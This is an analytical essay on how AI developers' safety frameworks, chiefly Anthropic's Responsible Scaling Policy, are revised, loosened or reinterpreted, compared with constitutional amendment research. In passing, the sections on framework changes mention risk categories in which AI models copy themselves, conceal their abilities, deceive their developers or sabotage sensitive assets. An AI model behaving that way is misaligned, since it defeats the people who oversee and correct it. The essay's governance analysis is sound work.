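Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding protections and could lower them if competitors did not follow. Since the 2026 rewrite, it begins with less demanding ones and promises to raise them in certain circumstances. It promises to match its competitors if they can all show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay its work as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that passes its threshold for automated research) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument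 that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Finally, if a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its work.

These promises leave out the case where a close competitor has weak protections, because Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead to give up nor strong precautions to match. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" a pause in cases the promises don't cover, but it doesn't commit to one. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

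A promise to match others has a further weakness if several companies make it. If two developers each promise to adopt costly protections once the other has, both can keep their promises indefinitely without adopting any. Of Anthropic's three promises, only the one about a clear lead requires the company to act first.

Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer the new arrangement to the old footnote. They argue that if a company could escape a pause by showing that its model added little to the existing danger, it would be tempted to claim this even when it wasn't true. That is a good argument for stating conditions openly. But an open condition still leaves the company free when the condition isn't met, so a rigidity score should count it as a limit on the commitment.

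### What the law adds when a framework changes

Until 2026, a developer that changed its framework answered only to public opinion. Three sets of rules now attach duties to the change itself.

| Rules | Duty when the framework changes | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
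| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Record how and why the text changed, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days | For breaches of the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Open for signature since 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

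SB 53 doesn't restrict what a large developer may change in its safety framework. The developer must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year, but it may replace a strict rule with a lenient one if it publishes the new text and its reasons. No official has to find the reasons convincing. The law therefore makes it risky to break a rule that is in force, but leaves the developer free to remove it. New York's act takes the same approach.

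Anthropic's RSP requires the new text to be public by the day it takes effect, while California law allows up to 30 days after the change. The law also requires the developer to justify the change, whereas the RSP's change clause requires only a record of the differences.

The duty applies to "material" changes, and the company is the first to judge which changes are material, which can be hard even for a company acting in good faith. Anthropic describes its April 2026 revision as mostly clarifying the text and not significant in substance, but acknowledges that one clarification involved some substantive changes to a capability threshold.

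The fines are small compared with the revenue of a large AI developer. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone would not deter such a company, but a penalty could still hurt it through publicity and by giving evidence to people suing it.

The European rules come closer to restricting the change itself. The Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, is voluntary, and a signatory may revise its framework without permission. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A revision that left such a risk uncontrolled could break the law, no matter how well the company explained it. The possible fines are also much larger. A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at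 its third-quarter rate of revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act applies to both.

These duties all apply to the document that a company uses to comply with the law. At Anthropic, that is the Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. If Anthropic loosened the RSP but left its compliance framework unchanged, the Californian duty to publish a justification would not seem to apply.

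In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a dispute over this arrangement between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei. Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP and objected that it has no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally. Amodei defended both the separate framework and the 2026 changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility, and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

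Flexibility is a legitimate aim when the technology changes so quickly. But if a company wants to be free to revise its promises, outsiders have the least reason to rely on those it leaves out of the legally enforceable document.

Developers can also try to influence the laws that govern these changes. One of Calvin's complaints was about a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Such a bill, if passed, could remove the duty to explain a change under California and New York law, unless the federal rules imposed their own.

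## How often safety frameworks have been revised, and in which direction

A safety framework's change clause determines who can rewrite it, and comparing successive versions shows how those people have used that power. Anthropic's RSP has the fullest record because it is the oldest framework and includes a dated change log at the back.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) logs the original policy and eight revisions.

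| Version | In effect from | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New thresholds, less detailed rules for tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A further weapons threshold, two thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Definition of the threshold for automated research |
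| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated research again, and who sees the full risk reports |

Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 but left the policy itself at version 3.4, so the update does not count as a revision.

By 6 December 2026 the policy was 3.2 years old and had gone through eight revisions, an average of 2.5 a year. The first four, ending with version 3.0, came over 2.4 years, or 1.6 a year, and the other four came in the next nine months, or 5.1 a year.

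The rate seems to have tripled, but four revisions in each period are too few to establish this. If revisions arrive at random around a steady average (a Poisson process), observing four gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 10.2 for the expected number. Dividing by the length of each period gives 0.4 to 4.2 revisions a year up to version 3.0, and 1.4 to 13.1 a year since. A constant rate of two or three a year would fit both periods.

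The nine months since version 3.0 make up 24 percent of the policy's life. If revisions came at a constant rate, the chance of at least four of the eight falling in those months would be about 10 percent. That figure makes the evidence for an acceleration look stronger than it is, because the dividing date comes from the revision record itself. The revisions were also not independent of one another, since Anthropic says it wrote version 3.1 after readers pointed out unclear wording in version 3.0. The burst of changes in spring 2026 may have been corrections after a rewrite, and Anthropic has made no revisions in the five months since July.

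Democracies amend their constitutions in 28 percent of years on average. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 67 or 100 percent of years, depending on when the year starts. It made no revisions in the policy's first twelve months, three in the next twelve and five in the twelve after that, so two of the three complete years had at least one. Counted by calendar year, 2024, 2025 and 2026 each had at least one.

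Both figures are far above 0.28, but the comparison is rough. Three years is a short record, and new texts often need early corrections. The United States, for example, adopted its first ten amendments within three years of its Constitution taking effect. The RSP also contains operating details, such as the interval between tests, that a country would leave to ordinary laws or regulations.

### Loosening and tightening in the change log

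A company that keeps adding safeguards can have the same revision rate as one that keeps removing them. A coder can distinguish the two by checking whether the new wording commits the developer to more or less than the old wording did. The table shows the results of this test for the 28 changes that Anthropic itemises in its log. The last column grades the most important change in each version on Tsebelis's three-class scale, where 3 is the highest.

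| Version | Loosening | Tightening | Neutral, unclear or disputable | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 3.0 | not itemised | not itemised | not itemised | 3 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 11 | |

The totals are almost even, but they leave out the largest change, the comprehensive rewrite in version 3.0. The log covers that rewrite in one sentence, with a link to an explanation elsewhere. A coder who counted only log entries would give it the same weight as the footnote change in version 2.2.

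Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy tightened some rules and loosened others. Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, began to require written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and expanded the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also doubled the interval between full rounds of tests and dropped a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy from a model's answers. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would previously have triggered stronger safeguards, but under version 2.0 it would trigger only further tests and faster preparation.

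Some entries are hard to code in either direction. Version 1.0 specified tests in advance, while version 2.0 required Anthropic to argue that a model is well short of a threshold. Whether the new requirement is more or less demanding depends on how good an argument reviewers insist on, since a fixed test is harder to argue with. In the log entry for version 3.3, Anthropic says only that the new weapons threshold "better" tracks the threat, so a coder would have to compare the two texts to see whether the threshold had become easier or harder to reach.

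Version 2.2 clearly loosened Anthropic's policy, but coders could disagree about how much. The policy's "ASL-3" security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model. It had never required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 dropped the requirement for sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, reasoning that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters and that few employees would be capable of theft. However, Anthropic put the standard into force in the same month, so it loosened the requirement just as it began to apply. A coder would put the change in class 1 based on its expected effect on risk, but might choose class 2 based on whom the standard must keep out.

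*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives some support to both. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies and led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic. He recalls that some people believed the standard covered even technical staff with authorised access. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks the company probably met the lower standard without some of the measures it had worked hardest on.

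Version 3.2 is the only revision in which every change tightened the rules. It gave the Trust its powers over outside review and required regular briefings for the trustees. Ten weeks later, version 3.4 loosened the requirement that all staff with ordinary clearance receive unredacted risk reports. Now at least 200 employees must receive them. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is plausible, but these readers are also a safeguard, because they can object if the public version hides something important. Because the minimum is fixed at 200, it will be a smaller share of the staff as the company grows.

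The log is also incomplete. Anthropic describes its entry for version 2.0 as a list of the most notable changes, but the entry omits the much broader exception for competitors' behaviour that Williams and Freund found in a footnote. None of the 28 itemised changes covers a later loosening of the clause on changing the policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the first two versions, quotes a promise in version 2.0 to publish a new text before any change takes effect. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may publish on the day the change takes effect. This difference is small, but it removes the public's only guaranteed advance notice.

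### A threshold that changed five times

Five of the eight revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.0 introduced it. Version 2.1 split it into a lower threshold, at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, at which it could dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 redefined it.

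Anthropic removed the lower threshold as its models were approaching it. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. The timing looks bad, but Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for a year by then, and Anthropic had already chosen to publish reports on this risk for its strongest models.

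Coders could disagree about the direction of the two later revisions. Version 3.0 defined the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. Doubling the rate is harder than doubling productivity, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

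Version 3.4 also made clear that the threshold is not reached when AI's help with research only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose AI capabilities had been improving by 10 points a year without help from AI. A chip shortage would now cut this to 4 points, but AI research tools bring it back up to 10. Progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace is not evidence of that.

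A coder could classify both revisions as loosening, because each ruled out a reading under which the threshold would be reached sooner. Several duties depend on that threshold, including Anthropic's promises to delay its work in certain competitive situations. A coder who accepts that Anthropic meant the narrower version from the start would classify both as neutral. Counting both as loosening changes the totals in the table to 11 to 8.

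A workable rule would be to compare the new text with the strictest reasonable reading of the old one, because outsiders can't check what a company privately meant, and those who relied on the strict reading have lost something. But the rule penalises a company for clearing up a genuine ambiguity, which may encourage it to leave its policy vague.

Anthropic soon reached the threshold despite the narrower definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public data, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the threshold had been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met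 the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public pledge not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company has measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed this pledge and several others.

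| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models without adequate safeguards | Pledge not to train or release them | No such pledge |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Company commitment at a higher level | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's work | Positive case that risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
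| Assessment of overall risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |
| Review of risk reports by outsiders | Not applicable | Required for the most capable models if the public version is heavily redacted |

Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this, and suggest that Anthropic may no longer consider these weapons likely routes to catastrophe. Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets as a category of risk. Anthropic kept the existing protections and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors did.

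The rewrite therefore loosened the policy's limits on what Anthropic may build and release, and tightened its duties to disclose. The added disclosure does not offset the looser limits, because a finding of unacceptable risk should have stopped a release under the old policy, at least in principle, while under the new one Anthropic can publish the finding and go ahead if it explains why the benefits justify the risk. For outsiders who want to know how far the policy binds Anthropic when stopping would hurt the company, the rewrite is a net loosening and belongs in class 3.

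Besides the behaviour of competitors, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. By the time a slower laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to withstand the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

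Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Such a definition would have made the pledge meaningless without removing it, and a coder who checked only whether the pledge was still there would have missed the change.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky defends the rewrite partly by arguing that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise the text at any time and had always included the exception for competitors. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was making a commitment it couldn't later abandon, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

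Karnofsky also argues that the old commitments were doing harm. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would pass the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without something close to a pause, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments because of this, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds. If he is right, a rule that would do too much damage to the company that follows it may distort the assessments that are supposed to trigger it.

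His critics mostly accept that the text allowed revision, but they object to how Anthropic's staff had described it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and recalls employees assuring him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. One of those employees, the researcher Evan Hubinger, had publicly dismissed a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new version but thinks that the company and its staff, including him, showed poor judgment in making the early commitments sound so firm.

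Both sides can be right, because the policy was easy to change on paper, but people who had reason to know this talked as if it were hard to change. Anyone who had scored the policy's change clause would have been less surprised by the rewrite than someone who relied on conversations with staff.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, because he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and it took a year of work. Mowshowitz reports that the Board approved the text only shortly before publication. Most of the delay came while staff were drafting the policy and persuading colleagues, before the one vote that a score such as Tsebelis's would count. This is good evidence that the RSP is harder to change than its formal score suggests, at least in its central commitments. But such resistance lasts only as long as colleagues object, and it did little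 to slow the four smaller revisions, which all took effect within 134 days of version 3.0.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly before it had to break the pledge. He still considers the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the pledge when making important decisions. In his view, public anger was what enforced the policy, and if the company can treat that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments, the new text contains only statements of intent. Neither he nor Habryka wants Anthropic to stop just because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks those who made the promise should be held to account.

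Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They value the risk reports, especially those on models that the public can't use, and think an honest policy is better than a pledge Anthropic would not have kept. They still expect that losing the pledge will make Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably dangerous model. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure, and suggest that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

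Anthropic has since delayed a model by six weeks, though it had not pledged to do so. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and was prepared to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but six weeks may be too short to qualify. The delay shows that Anthropic can be more cautious than its policy requires. But Anthropic did not write the delay into the RSP, so the company could end it early without revising the policy.

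### A revision or a replacement

Version 3.0 counts as one revision, like the other seven, if an amendment is defined by procedure. Albert defines amendments more narrowly, so version 3.0 counts as a dismemberment instead if it removed a basic commitment.

The best evidence that the pledge was basic comes from Anthropic. When it introduced version 2.0, which made many of the rules more flexible, the company said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 2.2, Anthropic used the pledge to explain what the policy was. *Time* magazine, which Mowshowitz quotes, called it the central pledge.

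By contrast, Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies into developing safeguards, try out rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks. Version 3.0 serves all three aims. It also kept the existing protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Board's final say over changes. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

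The case for dismemberment is stronger, because a public commitment should be judged mainly by what its author told the public, not by private hopes for what the policy would achieve. The exception for competitors weakens the case somewhat, since the pledge was never absolute, but a rule with an exception still differs from no rule. Mowshowitz's second post on the subject, *Dive Into The Details* (2026), treats version 3.0 as a new document.

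Whether version 3.0 counts as a revision or a replacement affects the revision rate. If it was a replacement, the old policy had three revisions in 2.4 years, or 1.2 a year, and the new one has had four in nine months. An index that restarted with each replacement, as counts of constitutional amendments do, would then omit the most important change. A better index for safety frameworks would keep one continuous history and mark the replacements in it.

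### Other developers' histories

OpenAI has revised its framework about a sixth as often as Anthropic. It published a trial version of the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025, and announced another rewrite in August 2026. That is one completed revision in 2.7 years, or 0.4 a year. OpenAI's framework is not necessarily harder to change, since its chief executive can approve a revision without a prior board vote. OpenAI made many changes in its one revision, while Anthropic issued several smaller revisions.

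OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents version 2 as having stronger requirements for reducing risks sufficiently. Outside accounts describe movement in both directions:

- **Persuasion.** OpenAI stopped evaluating models for their power to persuade, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in this area. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. This is a loosening.
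- **Competitors.** Version 2 introduced the clause that allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards after a rival's release, which is also a loosening.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two texts, considers the treatment of misaligned models used inside the company much better than before, but doubts that the safeguards amount to much of a commitment. This is a tightening, though perhaps a modest one.

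Coders could disagree about how to classify the change to OpenAI's release rule. Fortune contrasts the old promise not to release anything above medium risk with the new willingness to release high-risk models that have suitable safeguards. However, the old rating applied to a model after its safeguards were in place, so OpenAI could already release a very capable model if the safeguards brought its risk down to medium. How much the two rules differ depends on whether "sufficiently" reducing a high risk is as demanding as reducing it to medium. A coder who thinks it is would put version 2 in class 2, and one who considers the old limit central to the framework would choose class 3.

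Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in the next sixteen months, in February and September 2025. The February revision recommended a level of security for each capability threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. Both changes tightened the framework, but in the same text the company warned that its adoption of the protocols may depend on what others do. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. Both revisions fit class 2, and the September one mainly tightened the framework.

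xAI's history shows what a count of revisions can miss. Its draft framework of February 2025 covered only future models that were not yet in development, and the company promised a revised version within three months. It published one in August, about three months late. The new version was a tightening, because it turned a draft into a working policy, and probably class 2. A revision rate would record the change in August but not the missed deadline in May, when leaving the text alone was itself a failure to keep a promise.

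## Change that leaves the text as it is

A count of revisions can't capture informal change, just as it couldn't capture xAI's missed deadline. Constitutional scholars disagree about how much of a constitution's development is informal and whether a difficult amendment procedure encourages informal change.

### Courts, practice and disuse

Court rulings are the easiest kind of informal change to see. A court that settles constitutional disputes can give an old phrase a new meaning. The United States Supreme Court, for example, interpreted the Constitution as protecting a right to abortion and later overruled that interpretation. Negretto (2011), in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, also counts the decisions of legislatures and governments, and the informal practices of politicians, as informal change.

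Practice can change how a constitution works without changing its text. The US Constitution did not originally limit how many terms a president could serve, but George Washington left office after two, and no president served longer until Franklin Roosevelt, who won a third term in 1940. An amendment added a two-term limit to the text in 1951. A provision can also lapse through disuse. Canada's constitution still lets the federal government strike down provincial laws, but no government has done so since 1943.

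A court ruling has a date and usually comes with written reasons. The practice of US presidents serving no more than two terms had neither, and until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, nobody could be sure whether it was a rule or a series of personal choices. The loss of a power through disuse is even harder to date, since a power may go unused in a given year only because nobody needed it.

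Strauss (2001) argues in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* that the American constitutional order would look little different without a formal amendment process. In *The Relevance of Constitutional Amendments*, Denning and Vile identify two main claims in this argument, that amendments are often not necessary for constitutional change and that they are often not sufficient. For example, the Equal Rights Amendment failed, but during the 1970s the Supreme Court began striking down laws that treated men and women differently. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, yet southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

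Denning and Vile accept both claims but deny that they make amendments irrelevant. They think Strauss plays down some benefits of formal amendment and overlooks others. The word "often" also allows for many exceptions. No court could plausibly have moved the president's inauguration from March to January, as the Twentieth Amendment did in 1933. Negretto likewise argues that judges in Latin America can adapt a constitution gradually to new values, technology or policies, but that some changes need new words. Politicians also can't count on an independent court to give them the change they want.

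Even a weaker version of Strauss's argument is a problem for anyone measuring rigidity, because a score for the amendment procedure reflects only how hard it is to make changes by amendment, and the important changes may happen in other ways.

### Whether a hard procedure leads to reinterpretation

*On Amendment Difficulty and Informal Constitutional Change* (Griffin, 2015) describes a "simple model" of how formal amendment and judicial interpretation are linked. The US Constitution is hard to amend, but society's needs still change, and judicial review lets judges adapt the Constitution to them. On this model, pressure for change that can't get through the amendment procedure goes to the courts, so making a text harder to amend would partly defeat its own purpose.

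The American states amend their constitutions more than ten times as often as the country amends the federal one. Under the simple model, state courts should therefore have less updating to do. But Marshfield (2019) reports in *The People and Their Constitutions* that several of the states with the highest amendment rates also have the most informal change through constitutional litigation.

This is good evidence against the idea that easy amendment makes courts passive, but weaker evidence against substitution. Suppose the people of one state want twenty constitutional changes in a decade and get twelve by amendment and eight from the courts. In another state, people want five and get three by amendment and two from the courts. The first state has more of both because its people want more changes. If it made its amendment procedure much harder, some of the twelve amendments might still turn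 into lawsuits. To detect this, a researcher would have to hold demand constant or follow a state before and after it changed its procedure.

Some of Marshfield's examples fit the simple model. Federal agencies owe much of their legitimacy to informal constitutional change, whereas state agencies generally rest on explicit constitutional provisions that voters approved. Other examples show that one kind of change can prompt the other. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the procedures Congress had used to veto agencies' regulations, and amending the Constitution to restore them was close to impossible. When state courts issued similar rulings, reformers proposed amendments to restore the veto. South Dakota adopted one that lets a legislative committee suspend regulations, while voters in many other states rejected similar ones. By prompting such proposals, an active court may raise the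 amendment rate.

A third option is to replace the constitution altogether, as Latin American countries have often done. Negretto counts 193 constitutions there since independence, 103 of them in the twentieth century. The twentieth-century ones lasted 22.6 years on average, compared with 76.6 years for western European constitutions since 1789. Negretto argues that politicians are more likely to replace a constitution when they can't adapt it through amendments or court rulings, and reports statistical support for this. Reinterpretation may therefore help a constitution survive.

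Whether difficulty of amendment *justifies* reinterpretation is a separate question. Many American lawyers think it weakens the case for originalism, the view that judges should apply the meaning a text had when it was adopted. Coan and Desai argue in *Difficulty of Amendment and Interpretative Choice* that this view depends on contestable premises, and that if those are wrong, difficulty might strengthen the case for originalism. For example, someone who believes the founders made amendment hard in order to prevent change will not want judges to change the Constitution through interpretation.

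An AI company has less need to reinterpret its rules because it can amend them more easily. Anthropic's Board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy with a single vote and has approved four revisions since February. If the officer who applies the policy finds a rule out of date, the company can propose new wording. The simple model predicts little reinterpretation of a text this flexible, but the experience of the American states gives reason not to rely on that prediction.

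### Measuring the gap between text and practice

Counting reinterpretations across many countries would mean reading thousands of court rulings. Researchers have instead measured whether governments do what their constitutions promise.

The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg produced the first such dataset, in an article called "Sham Constitutions". Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, describe how it works. Law and Versteeg coded 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010 for fifteen rights, from freedom of religion to education. For each right that a constitution promises, the country earns up to one point depending on how well it protects the right in practice. The score is

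*points earned for promised rights* ÷ *number of promised rights*

If a country promises ten rights, fully protects four, half protects two and ignores the other four, it scores (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5. A country that promises only two rights and fully protects both gets a score of 1, even if it tortures prisoners, as long as its constitution doesn't forbid torture.

Law summarised the results in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (I-CONnect, 2012). Sudan had the worst record, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst twenty-five, although a Ugandan law lecturer had just called his country's constitution an illusion. Law points out that countries that promise little do fairly well on this measure however they behave.

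Practice was harder to code than text. Law and Versteeg needed five sources for it, and had to decide such things as what literacy rate would show that a government was honouring a right to education. Gutmann and colleagues used one source for practice, the Varieties of Democracy project, in which country experts rate political institutions. They took the constitutional promises from the Comparative Constitutions Project. Their database covers fourteen rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020, almost 10,900 country-years.

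When a constitution contains a rule, the country scores 1 if the government follows it and 0 if the government breaks it. If the constitution omits the rule, the country scores 0.5 whatever the government does. Most of the ratings have five levels, and a government complies if it is in the top two, which allows for occasional lapses but not for systematic disregard. Gutmann and colleagues then sort the rules into four areas: property and the legal system, political participation, civil liberties, and protection from killing, slavery and torture. They use factor analysis to weight the rules within each area, and average the four results.

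Treating silence as 0.5 makes the result depend on the number of promises. The table shows this effect using a plain average over fourteen rules instead of the statistical weights.

| Constitution | Share of promises kept | Average with 0.5 for silence |
|---|---|---|
| One promise, kept | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Five promises, all kept | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| One promise, broken | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Five promises, all broken | 0.00 | 0.32 |

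The choice between the two versions of the index matters little for countries, because the average constitution contains more than nine of the fourteen rules. The two versions correlate at 0.92, and both show compliance rising over the past century, mostly around 1990. Compliance has a correlation of 0.72 with democracy but only 0.26 with income per head. Countries whose constitutions promise more do not comply noticeably less.

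Compliance was about half a standard deviation higher under constitutions that allow a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating them. Requiring officials to swear an oath to the constitution made no clear difference. The comparison controls for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends, but a country may adopt a dismissal clause in the same year that it gets rid of a dictator, so the clause may not account for the whole difference in compliance.

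The Varieties of Democracy project also asks experts how far the executive respects the constitution as a whole, and their ratings are rather different from the new index, with a correlation of 0.67. The experts have recently rated China above the United States, and they rated compliance in Algeria before 1962, when it had no constitution of its own. Gutmann and colleagues also object that nobody knows whether experts apply their own reading of the constitution or wait for a court to find a violation.

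That objection points to a limit of all these measures. In the invented chess club, the committee reinterpreted "guest" and the treasurer ignored closing time. A gap score would count both as departures from the text. Because the score measures how far people obey the rule as the coder reads it, it can't separate the part of the gap caused by a new official reading from the part caused by disregard.

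If applied to safety frameworks, gap scores would also reward companies for removing promises. A company that makes ten promises and keeps eight scores 0.8. If it deletes the two it broke, its score rises to 1 although its conduct is the same. Counting each deleted promise as half kept limits the rise to 0.9 but doesn't prevent it. A framework's gap score therefore means little without a record of its revisions.

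### Who interprets the RSP

Courts that reinterpret a constitution are usually separate from the government and publish their reasons. Anthropic gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same employee also proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions on development and release, and receives reports of possible violations. A government would normally divide these jobs among a legislature, an executive and a court.

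To change the policy's words, the Board must consult the Trust and vote, and the company must publish the result. One person can change how the policy is interpreted, and the policy doesn't require anyone to write down the reasons, inform the Board or tell the public. The two routes would score almost the same on Tsebelis's scale, 0.5 for one person's consent and 0.51 for a Board vote with consultation. The main difference between them is that a Board vote leaves a public record.

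The officer's judgment matters because so many duties depend on words like "significantly" and "noteworthy". For example, Anthropic promises an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. The comparison is with the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, which prevents an officer from changing the rule in practice by treating each small increase in capability as insignificant. Suppose each new model is 8 percent better than the last on some agreed measure and the officer regards 10 percent as significant. The first release would not trigger an analysis, but the second would, because it is about 17 percent above the baseline.

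Another clause says that outsiders must review a risk report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version. The report counts as significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust thinks so. The phrase is vague, but it is harder to interpret loosely because all four would have to agree. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, so outsiders may soon be able to see how the clause works in practice.

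### Five forms of informal change in frameworks

When Anthropic replaced some of the tests in its policy without amending the text, it in effect treated the named tests as examples. If it had not disclosed this in its 2024 review, that looser reading would have become the rule in practice.

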